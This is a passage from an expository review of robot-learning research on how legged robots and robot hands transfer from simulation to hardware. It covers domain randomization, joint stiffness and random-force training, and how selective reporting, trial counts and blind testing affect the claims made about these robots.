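| Uphill slope | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |
| Downhill slope | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

Each of these quantities had a single value in training, so the robot handled values outside its training range without help from randomization. But the conditions were mild. A 4° slope is much less demanding than a snowfield, and the real robot could climb slopes only about a third as steep as the simulated one could. Xie and colleagues tested only one policy per gait on the real robot, to avoid damaging it, and don't give trial counts. A robot that stayed upright also passed even if it didn't follow the commanded speed.

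### Soft joints and velocity readings

Xie and colleagues tested whether the design of the policies explained the disagreement. The earlier team's policies received no measurement of the body's speed and controlled the joints stiffly, with Kp = 220 in the torque rule. Xie and colleagues' own policies used an estimate of the body's speed and Kp = 40. They changed each of these choices separately, with and without randomization, and trained three policies for every version. Their stiff version used Kp = 160 because higher values could make the robot unstable.

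The randomized versions varied mass by 20%, inertia by 50%, Kp by 20 in either direction, and the delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds. These are the average limits in simulation and the outcome on the real robot:

| Version | Added weight | Delay | Sideways push | Uphill | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original design | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | 13° | Worked |
| Pace, no body speed | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | 4° | Failed |
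| Pace, no body speed, randomized | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | 4° | Failed |
| Trot, original design | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | 11° | Worked |
| Trot, stiff joints | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | 10° | Failed |
| Trot, stiff joints, randomized | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | 12° | Failed |

Randomization more than doubled the delay that the policies could tolerate, but it did not make either design robust. It also seemed to lower the weight the robot could carry, although mass was one of the randomized parameters. That drop is uncertain for the stiff trot because its three unrandomized policies varied widely.

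Without a reading of its body's speed, the pacing robot could not control its sideways drift and often fell to the side. Adding sideways pushes during training didn't help. Training with varied physics can teach a policy to use its sensor readings more cautiously, but it can't make up for a missing reading that the policy needs and can't work out from the others.

The effect of stiffness follows from the torque rule. Suppose the ground stops a joint 0.05 radian (about three degrees) short of the expected angle. The torque changes by 2 newton-metres with Kp = 40 and by 8 newton-metres with Kp = 160. Small errors in timing therefore produce much larger forces in a stiff leg. The stiff Laikago sometimes kicked a foot backwards because the policy acted as if the foot were on the ground when it was still in the air.

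Later work supports the point about stiffness. In *Tune to Learn* (2026), Bronars, Park and Agrawal compared a grid of joint settings and found that stiff, heavily damped joints made transfer worse. *ECO* (2026) reports that softer ankles made a real humanoid much more robust to varied terrain and errors in the simulator. But *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that low stiffness worked better for some tasks and high stiffness for others.

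Joint settings also don't fully determine how a robot behaves. Bronars and colleagues trained one policy with soft joints to resist pushes firmly and another with stiff joints to yield to them. Similarly, in *HuMBLE* (2026), the ankles of a real Unitree G1 moved too stiffly, and the team responded by making the simulated ground rougher. Rough ground can teach a policy to yield, so varied terrain and soft joints may be partly the same explanation.

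### When randomization helped the Laikago and when it slowed it down

Xie and colleagues also randomized the physics for their original, soft-jointed design. The trot's top speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and on the real robot. They call such policies too conservative because the policies give up speed to handle errors that the real robot doesn't have. They don't report how this version did in the other robustness tests, which would have been the most useful comparison.

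Delay was the exception. The policies trained without randomization failed when the delay exceeded about 17 milliseconds, but a policy trained with only the delay randomized, up to 20 milliseconds, could handle 32 milliseconds in simulation and on the real robot. This is some of the cleanest evidence that randomization can cause robustness outside the training range, because only the randomization of delay differed between the policies, and the team knew the exact delay, having added it themselves. The project page has films of policies with and without randomization at the 32-millisecond delay, which Xie and colleagues list among their robustness tests, but again they give no trial counts.

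The robot's actual delay was under 4 milliseconds, so the extra tolerance for delay did not help in normal operation. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend finding out in simulation which errors matter and randomizing only those. This advice is sensible for ordinary transfer but harder to follow for conditions that were never simulated, because a team may not know what they are.

In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) reduce the errors instead. They hang the robot in the air, move its joints for 20 to 60 seconds, and search for the friction, inertia and delay that make the simulated joints move the same way. They report reliable transfer on several legged robots without randomizing these quantities, though they still vary the ground friction, the terrain and the pushes on the robot. Their result suggests that a team can replace guesses about the robot's body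 with measurements, but it doesn't show that a policy can transfer without training in varied surroundings.

### Random forces instead of random parameters

Randomizing dozens of parameters takes a lot of tuning. A simpler method keeps the simulator's parameters fixed and pushes the robot's joints, and sometimes the objects it handles, with random forces. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, compared the two methods on a real robot arm. The arm had to reach a point, push a puck to a target, and tilt a plate so that an object slid to a target. These are the success rates of policies without memory, from 21 trials each for reaching and pushing and seven for sliding:

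| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 19% | 19% | 0% |
| Random parameters | 62% | 33% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% |

In the pushing task, a gap as large as the one between random forces and random parameters would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Part of the gap came from learning rather than transfer, since the policy trained with random parameters succeeded in only 55% of trials even in simulation. Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces did no worse overall and took hours rather than days to tune. In the sliding task, the policy trained with random parameters was again too cautious. The object never fell off the plate, but it never reached the target either. With random forces, it fell in 57% of trials and reached the target once.

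Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, first posted in 2022, adapted the method to legged robots. In half of the simulated worlds, each joint receives a new random torque at every control step. In the other half, it receives a random torque that stays fixed for the whole run. A fixed torque acts much like a load or a badly calibrated joint, because it shifts the angle at which the joint comes to rest:

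shift = added torque / Kp.

On ANYmal C, with Kp = 80, a torque of 20 newton-metres shifts an otherwise unloaded joint by 0.25 radian, or about 14 degrees.

In simulated tests on stairs, policies trained this way often did about as well as one trained with randomized parameters and a detailed model of the motors. They coped with added weight much better than policies trained with constantly changing torques alone. Campanaro and colleagues then put the best policy on a real ANYmal, with an arm on its back that the simulator had not included. They also used the method to train a policy for a real A1, which withstood kicks and recovered from slips on wet ground. They didn't run the competing policies on the real robots, so although the method worked on hardware, we don't know whether it works better there than the others.

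These results weaken the case for broad parameter ranges, but not for varied training in general, since random forces also make every simulated run different. Forces don't reproduce the slow response of real motors, however, so *HiLo* (2025) adds random delays for a humanoid.

### A heavier humanoid on a gym mat

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest hardware test of conditions absent from training. The team trained policies for TOCABI, a humanoid weighing about 100 kilograms, in three ways: with randomized parameters, with random forces, and with torques from a small neural network. This network works much like the random network adversary that disturbed OpenAI's simulated hand.

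All three methods worked on an ordinary laboratory floor. The team then fitted different feet, each 3 kilograms heavier, added batteries to the body and had the robot walk over a gym mat 6 centimetres thick. Each method had three separately trained policies:

| Training | Result on the mat |
|---|---|
| Random parameters | All three policies fell |
| Random forces | Some crossed; others fell or veered badly |
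| Torques from a random network | All three crossed |

Two groups of three would separate completely by chance one time in ten, so the evidence is only suggestive. A simulated test with soft, rough ground and altered feet gave the same ranking. But when Cha and colleagues widened the usual parameter ranges in simulation, random parameters did better than random forces, 89.5% to 77.9%. Success at the edges of the training ranges therefore predicted success on the mat poorly.

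The comparison may be unfair to randomized parameters. Cha and colleagues chose intermediate ranges because these gave the most accurate walking in standard conditions. They write that wider ranges generally improve robustness outside training, but don't report testing their wider set on the mat. They also had no policy trained without any disturbance, so the test can't show whether randomized parameters helped a little or not at all.

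### What the rival explanations predict

At least six explanations could account for a robot's success in conditions it never trained on:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Broad randomization | With narrower ranges, an otherwise identical policy fails |
| Memory | A policy that sees only the present moment fails |
| Soft joints | Stiffer joints cause failure even with randomization |
| Varied terrain | Training on flat ground causes failure on uneven ground |
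| Built-in stepping | A policy that has to invent its own gait fails |
| Forgiving task | Almost any reasonable training succeeds |

The Laikago fits the prediction about soft joints best. It also shows that memory isn't necessary for mild disturbances, although memory made a large difference for the simulated ANYmal on steps. Memory may be most useful when training conditions vary so much that no single way of moving suits them all. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025), policies without a record of past readings failed to perform consistently under broad randomization. But on the robot arm, Valassakis and colleagues found that memory usually hurt performance, perhaps because their runs lasted only six to eight seconds. The effects of memory and randomization may therefore depend on each other, and removing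 either one could make it look like the sole cause of the robustness.

The evidence about terrain comes from robots trained only on flat ground. Smith and colleagues' A1 did badly on rugged simulated ground even though its training had randomized the physics. The G1 lost its balance on basalt, but its simulated ground was also too hard, which may have contributed.

A built-in stepping motion seems helpful but not essential. *CPG-RL* (2022), which gives an A1 a built-in rhythm, reports that randomization was "not strictly needed" for transfer. But Kumar and colleagues' A1 had no such rhythm and still walked through mud.

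How much randomization helps depends on the difficulty of the task. When Peng, Coumans and colleagues had the Laikago step in place, it scored 0.82 without randomization and 0.85 with it, but the gap was large for trotting.

### Why the robot hand gave a different result

On OpenAI's robot hand, policies trained with wider randomization transferred better, and removing the varied physics made the block-turning policy much worse. Terrain and built-in stepping can't explain this, since the hand experiments involved neither. Memory, joint stiffness and task difficulty can't explain it either if they were the same with and without randomization. Randomization therefore seems to have improved ordinary transfer on the hand.

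This is compatible with the Laikago result if randomization matters mainly when the simulator's errors are larger than an unrandomized policy can tolerate. The Laikago's unrandomized policy tolerated a delay of about 16 milliseconds, and the real delay was under 4, so randomizing the delay did not help. When Xie and colleagues raised the delay to 32 milliseconds on the same robot, the randomized policy had a clear advantage.

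The hand probably had larger simulation errors to begin with, because its tendons and its many shifting contacts with the block are hard to simulate. A dropped block also ends the trial, while a walking robot can often correct a bad step with the next one. If this explanation is right, a more accurate simulator should also have helped the hand, and it did when OpenAI improved its model of the fingers. In a similar case from 2018, described by He and Xu, a four-legged robot needed a better motor model before randomization was enough.

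The same reasoning suggests that the Laikago policy trained without randomization would have failed on ground much rougher than a 4° slope, and Xie and colleagues expected this too. They note that policies with memory, like ANYmal's, can cross terrain that theirs can't, and that such policies need randomized surroundings in training. They consider this consistent with randomizing only what matters.

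## How selective reporting inflates the reports

Xie and colleagues didn't say how many attempts lay behind the limits they reported for the real Laikago. Many other results have similar gaps, which matter because readers see only the attempts that a team describes or films. Selective reporting means showing or publishing successes more often than failures, whether or not on purpose. It can make a policy look more reliable than it is, even if every clip is genuine and every published number is correct.

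### Six points where selection enters

- Teams choose which disturbances to try and which to show. OpenAI presented the glove, the straps and the giraffe as examples of what it had tried on its robot hand.
- They choose which attempts to publish. Kumar and colleagues label their films of the A1 as selected runs.
- They decide when to stop testing. In the A1's indoor tests, the team stopped after two trials if a controller failed badly, but had no matching rule for successes.
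- They decide whether a rescue or a stuck robot counts as a failure. Lee and colleagues reported a zero failure rate for the DARPA missions, in one of which a robot got stuck for good.
- They pick the baseline. Neither the ANYmal team nor the A1 team ran a matched policy without randomization on the real robot.
- Researchers and journals decide which papers appear. The collapse of OpenAI's 2018 block-turning policy on the revised hand came out in a paper about its better successor.

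The blind ANYmal policy has a similar history to the block-turning policy. Its worst published performance, on an indoor obstacle course, appeared in the paper that introduced the policy with a map. In both cases, a failure was published when the older policy served as the baseline for something new. If a policy failed and had no successor, its failure might never be published.

Selection can also make robots look worse. Shi and colleagues searched for the disturbances most likely to topple ANYmal, Smith and colleagues chose conditions outside the training range, and journalists at the Beijing races wrote about the most spectacular falls. The two research teams explained how they chose their tests, so readers can allow for the selection, which they usually can't do when they see only a film of a success.

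### Twenty stunts and a six-clip video

Suppose a team thinks up 20 stunts, such as walking over ice or carrying on after a kick, and gives its robot three attempts at each. If the policy succeeds in 20% of attempts, the chance of at least one good clip of a given stunt is

1 − 0.8³ = 49%.

The team can therefore expect good clips of about ten stunts. If it needs six for a video, it will have enough about 97% of the time. A policy that succeeds in 90% of attempts will almost always provide enough. Since either policy would very probably yield enough clips, viewers can barely tell from the video which one the team used.

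The team made two choices here: it dropped the stunts that never worked, and it hid the failed attempts at those that did. Calculating the effect of each choice separately shows which one costs viewers more information. The last column gives the ratio between the two probabilities, which is how strongly the video favours the better policy:

| What the six successful clips represent | Chance with the 20% policy | Chance with the 90% policy | Ratio |
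|---|---|---|---|
| Any six of 20 stunts, three attempts each | 97% | Almost 100% | 1.03 to 1 |
| Any six of 20 stunts, one attempt each | 20% | Almost 100% | 5 to 1 |
| Six stunts fixed in advance, up to three attempts each | 1.4% | 99% | 74 to 1 |
| Six stunts fixed in advance, one attempt each | 0.006% | 53% | 8,300 to 1 |

Viewers could see the same six clips in all four cases. At least with these numbers, fixing the stunts in advance restores more of the clips' value as evidence than ruling out repeat attempts does. The better policy would also fail the strictest test almost half the time, which may be one reason few teams set themselves such a test.

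Even in the first case, the video's six varied clips are decent evidence that the policy isn't hopeless, because a policy that succeeds in only 5% of attempts could fill the video only about 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that all stunts are equally hard and that attempts are independent. Real stunts differ in difficulty, so the video will tend to show the easier ones, and the robot's success rate on them will be higher than on the full list.

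### How the main cases compare

A reader can correct for selection only with some facts about how the team ran the test. The main cases differ widely in how many of these facts are available:

| Case | Trial count stated | Failures reported | Disturbances fixed in advance | Baseline | Independent testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hand, undisturbed | 10 per policy | Yes | One random scramble | Policy with hand-set ranges | No |
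| OpenAI hand, glove and giraffe | No | No | Not stated | None | No |
| ANYmal, forest | No | Only the baseline's, uncounted | Not stated | Model-based controller | No |
| ANYmal, DARPA missions | 4 | In the team's later account | Course set by organizers | None | Organizers |
| A1, outdoors | No | Yes, as rates | Not stated | None | No |
| A1, indoors | Usually 5 per test | Yes | Not stated | Unitree's controller | No |
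| Skild AI, damaged robots | No | A few falls described | Not stated | Single-robot controller, once | No |
| Unitree G1, snowfield | Steps only | None | Not stated | None | No |
| Beijing half marathon, 2025 | 21 robots | Yes | Course set by organizers | Other entrants | Organizers |
| G1, sand and basalt | No | Yes | Five set speeds | Hard-ground policy | No |
| ANYmal, adversarial test | In simulation only | Yes | Only the limits | Random pushes, on a simpler policy | Partly |
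| Laikago without randomization | No | As limits | Same list as in simulation | Randomized versions | No |

Outside organizers ran only the competitions, and the courses there were poor tests of conditions never simulated. The reports do not give the number of attempts for the conditions furthest from training, such as mud, snow and a blanket over the robot hand, so the most surprising claims are among the least documented.

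The baselines in the table are also less useful than they appear, because most differ from the new policy in many ways at once. The hard-ground policy on sand and the randomized Laikago policies are the closest matches.

### Selection that occurred and selection that could have

The direct evidence of selection comes from the teams themselves. The A1 team admits it by using the word "selected" on its project page. OpenAI describes its disturbances as examples, which implies that there may have been others. The ANYmal team's totals for the DARPA final omit the robot that got stuck in a railway track, although the team reported it separately.

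Lee and colleagues point out that their speed and energy figures for the forest leave out the baseline's falls, which understates their policy's advantage.

In the other cases with a "No" under trial count, selective reporting was possible, but the record doesn't show that it happened. The team may have walked ANYmal through the forest once or fifty times, and may have chosen the route because it was difficult. Because the count is missing, a reader can reasonably consider a wider range of failure rates, but has no grounds to assume that the team hid falls.

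There is also evidence against selection in one case. OpenAI said that it had not picked a favourable scramble for its counted cube trials, and it published the result of every trial. Those trials were undisturbed, however, and the team's test with the glove was informal.

Even when runs are labeled "selected", readers can't tell how much the selection inflated the result without a log of every attempt. Ten selected runs could have come from twelve attempts or two hundred.

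### How robot-learning papers report trials

Kress-Gazit and colleagues write that papers in the field often give a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the definition of success. *PhAIL*, a test of robot policies by the company Positronic Robotics, includes a review of 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested policies on real robots. The papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave a confidence interval or a paired test. The company chose them as well-known examples of one type of policy, so they may not represent the whole field.

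These papers mostly concern robot arms. Evaluation standards for legged robots seem less developed. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) calls evaluation frameworks for walking robots "currently limited" and contrasts them with work on manipulation. According to *A Survey of Legged Robotics in Non-Inertial Environments* (2026), repeatable physical tests and standard benchmarks are beginning to emerge for robots on ordinary ground, but researchers still mostly define their own tests for robots on moving platforms, such as ships.

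A stated count can also mislead if the team hasn't defined success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues report that three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while setting it down. Two called this a failure and the third called it a success. They recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write detailed criteria beforehand and that someone else do the judging.

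The choice of starting positions also matters. In another of their experiments, two shirt-folding policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth. A tester who gave one policy more of the easy positions could have made it look much better than the other. For a walking robot, the equivalent of the starting position is the exact path it takes through a patch of undergrowth.

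Teams can also choose among measures after seeing the results. *PhAIL* compared four policies that picked objects out of a bin. One of them ranked third by average time per object relative to a person, but first by how often it beat the person's time. Both rankings are legitimate and use the same trials, so a team that wanted to promote this policy could have published only the second.

### Blind comparisons, stopping rules and shared tests

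Several groups now use methods that make selection harder. One of the most thorough examples is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute. The institute compared policies for a pair of robot arms as follows:

1. The tester sets up the objects to match a stored picture of the starting position.
2. A program runs every policy once from that position, in random order, without telling the tester which one is running.
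3. The tester restores the starting position before each run and answers yes-or-no questions about what the robot did.
4. After all the policies have had their turn, the tester moves on to the next position.

Each policy had 50 trials per task and condition. Other staff then checked about 27% of the nearly 2,700 runs and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of those they checked. The institute also made the tasks hard enough that policies would succeed about half the time, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that rate. A maker filming a demonstration has an incentive to choose easier tasks.

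On the project's web page, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues note that 50 trials usually give a confidence interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and that many robotics papers "may be measuring statistical noise". *Physical AI* calculates that reliably distinguishing a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% rate takes about 356 trials of each. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials per task for resolving differences smaller than ten points. That minimum is too low, because with 100 trials of each policy, a standard test would detect even the ten-point difference between 60% and 70% only about a third of the time.

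Blind testing in a single session deals with a different problem, changes in the surroundings. In *PhAIL*, one policy completed 58% of its work when the camera and the target bin were on the same side and 36% when they were on opposite sides. That gap is larger than the gap between the two best policies. The company published a video and sensor record of every run. The operators didn't know which policy was running, but the person who reviewed the unclear runs saw the videos and may have recognized a policy from the way it moved. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) uses the same kind of blind, interleaved trials on a pair of arms and describes them as best practice.

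Stopping a test as soon as it shows a difference makes false positives more likely, though statistical methods can correct for this. If two policies are equally good and a team compares them after each of five equal batches of trials, stopping when an ordinary 5% test shows a significant difference, the team will find one about 14% of the time in large samples. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, warn that adding trials after an inconclusive result and rerunning the test is a form of p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. They say that adding trials in this way is common outside robotics but don't estimate how common it is in robotics.

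Their alternative is a sequential test. The team sets the maximum number of trials and an acceptable error rate beforehand. After each pair of trials, it uses a fixed rule to decide whether to declare a winner or continue. The rule accounts for the repeated checks, so the total chance of declaring a false winner stays below the chosen error rate. The method needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. It works for any policy with a yes-or-no result, including one trained in simulation. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to partial scores, such as the share of a task completed, and reports savings of 25% to 35% from stopping early.

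Shared evaluation can supply the independent testers that most of the cases lacked. In RoboArena, seven institutions compare policies in pairs, and the testers don't know which policy is which. But independent testing doesn't guarantee careful reporting. Abuelsamen points out that RoboArena reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials for each policy, despite running thousands of trials.

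Most of this work involves robot arms on a table, where a tester can put the objects back after each trial. A walking robot leaves footprints in mud and breaks branches, so it never crosses quite the same ground twice. Testers can still run two policies in random order over neighbouring strips, keep the person judging from knowing which one is running, and decide on the number of crossings beforehand.

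### A better policy in simulation that did worse on the robot

In *LoComposition* (June 2026), Kordos, Franz and colleagues trained policies for Unitree's Go2 quadruped on simulated stairs, platforms, slopes and rough ground with randomized friction. Two of their methods differed only in whether the reward included a penalty for using energy. The researchers trained each method 12 times and recorded how hard the simulated terrain became before the robot stopped progressing. The policies reached an average level of 3.72 without the penalty and 3.11 with it.

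They then ran both kinds of policy on the real robot at a commanded speed of one metre per second, with five trials per course. Any intervention by a person counted as a failure:

| Course | Without energy penalty | With energy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Upward ramp and 10 cm platform | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 10 cm and 20 cm platforms and downward ramp | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

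Across the two obstacle courses, the policy that looked better in simulation succeeded in 3 of 10 trials and the other in 9 of 10. If the two policies were equally good, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time. Five trials per course are too few to measure a success rate precisely, but they were enough to overturn the ranking from simulation.

Kordos and colleagues suggest that the gait explains the reversal. The policy without the penalty made the robot bound, with all four feet off the ground about a quarter of the time, so small timing errors mattered more. To check this in simulation, they added a 20-millisecond delay to the controls. The error in speed rose from 0.17 to 0.47 metres per second without the penalty, but only from 0.19 to 0.26 with it.

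The obstacles resembled those in training, so the study provides little evidence about conditions never simulated. It does show how a team's choices can affect the results. Publishing only simulated scores would have led the team to recommend the wrong policy, and letting someone lift the robot over a platform and continue might have made the recorded differences much smaller. The researchers were testing their own proposal, the energy penalty, so blind trials would have made the result more convincing. For a single 10-centimetre platform, they report results only for the policy with the penalty.

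### The case for demonstrations

Xie and colleagues limited their tests on the real Laikago to avoid damaging it, and one A1's hind leg came off at the joint on a staircase. If every baseline had to fail ten times, a laboratory could lose its only robot. Stopping early is reasonable in such cases if the team reports where it stopped and why.

Running the 356 trials per policy that *Physical AI* calculates would also take about 60 hours for two policies, at five minutes per trial and before any repairs. *FAVLA* (2026), which reports force-sensitive control of a robot arm, gives the cost of real-robot evaluation as the reason for leaving out error bars and significance tests. Cost is a good reason for running few trials, but not for leaving out error bars, because anyone can calculate a confidence interval from the trials already done. Readers can do this for *FAVLA*, which states its trial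 numbers, but not for a film that gives no count.

OpenAI published an uncut film of the robot hand solving a scrambled cube, which rules out a splice between attempts or a rescue that was edited out, but not earlier failed attempts. If the hand solves a cube one time in five, a team will need five attempts on average to film a solution, and that film will look the same as one made on the first try.

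The best defence of these reports is that a single success is enough to support some claims. Lee and colleagues write that, before their work, someone could have believed that the limits of simulators would fundamentally restrict what robots trained in them could do outdoors. One genuine walk through mud refutes the strong form of that belief. But they also write that the robot "reliably trots" through mud, snow and running water, and supporting that claim would require counting both the successful and the failed walks.
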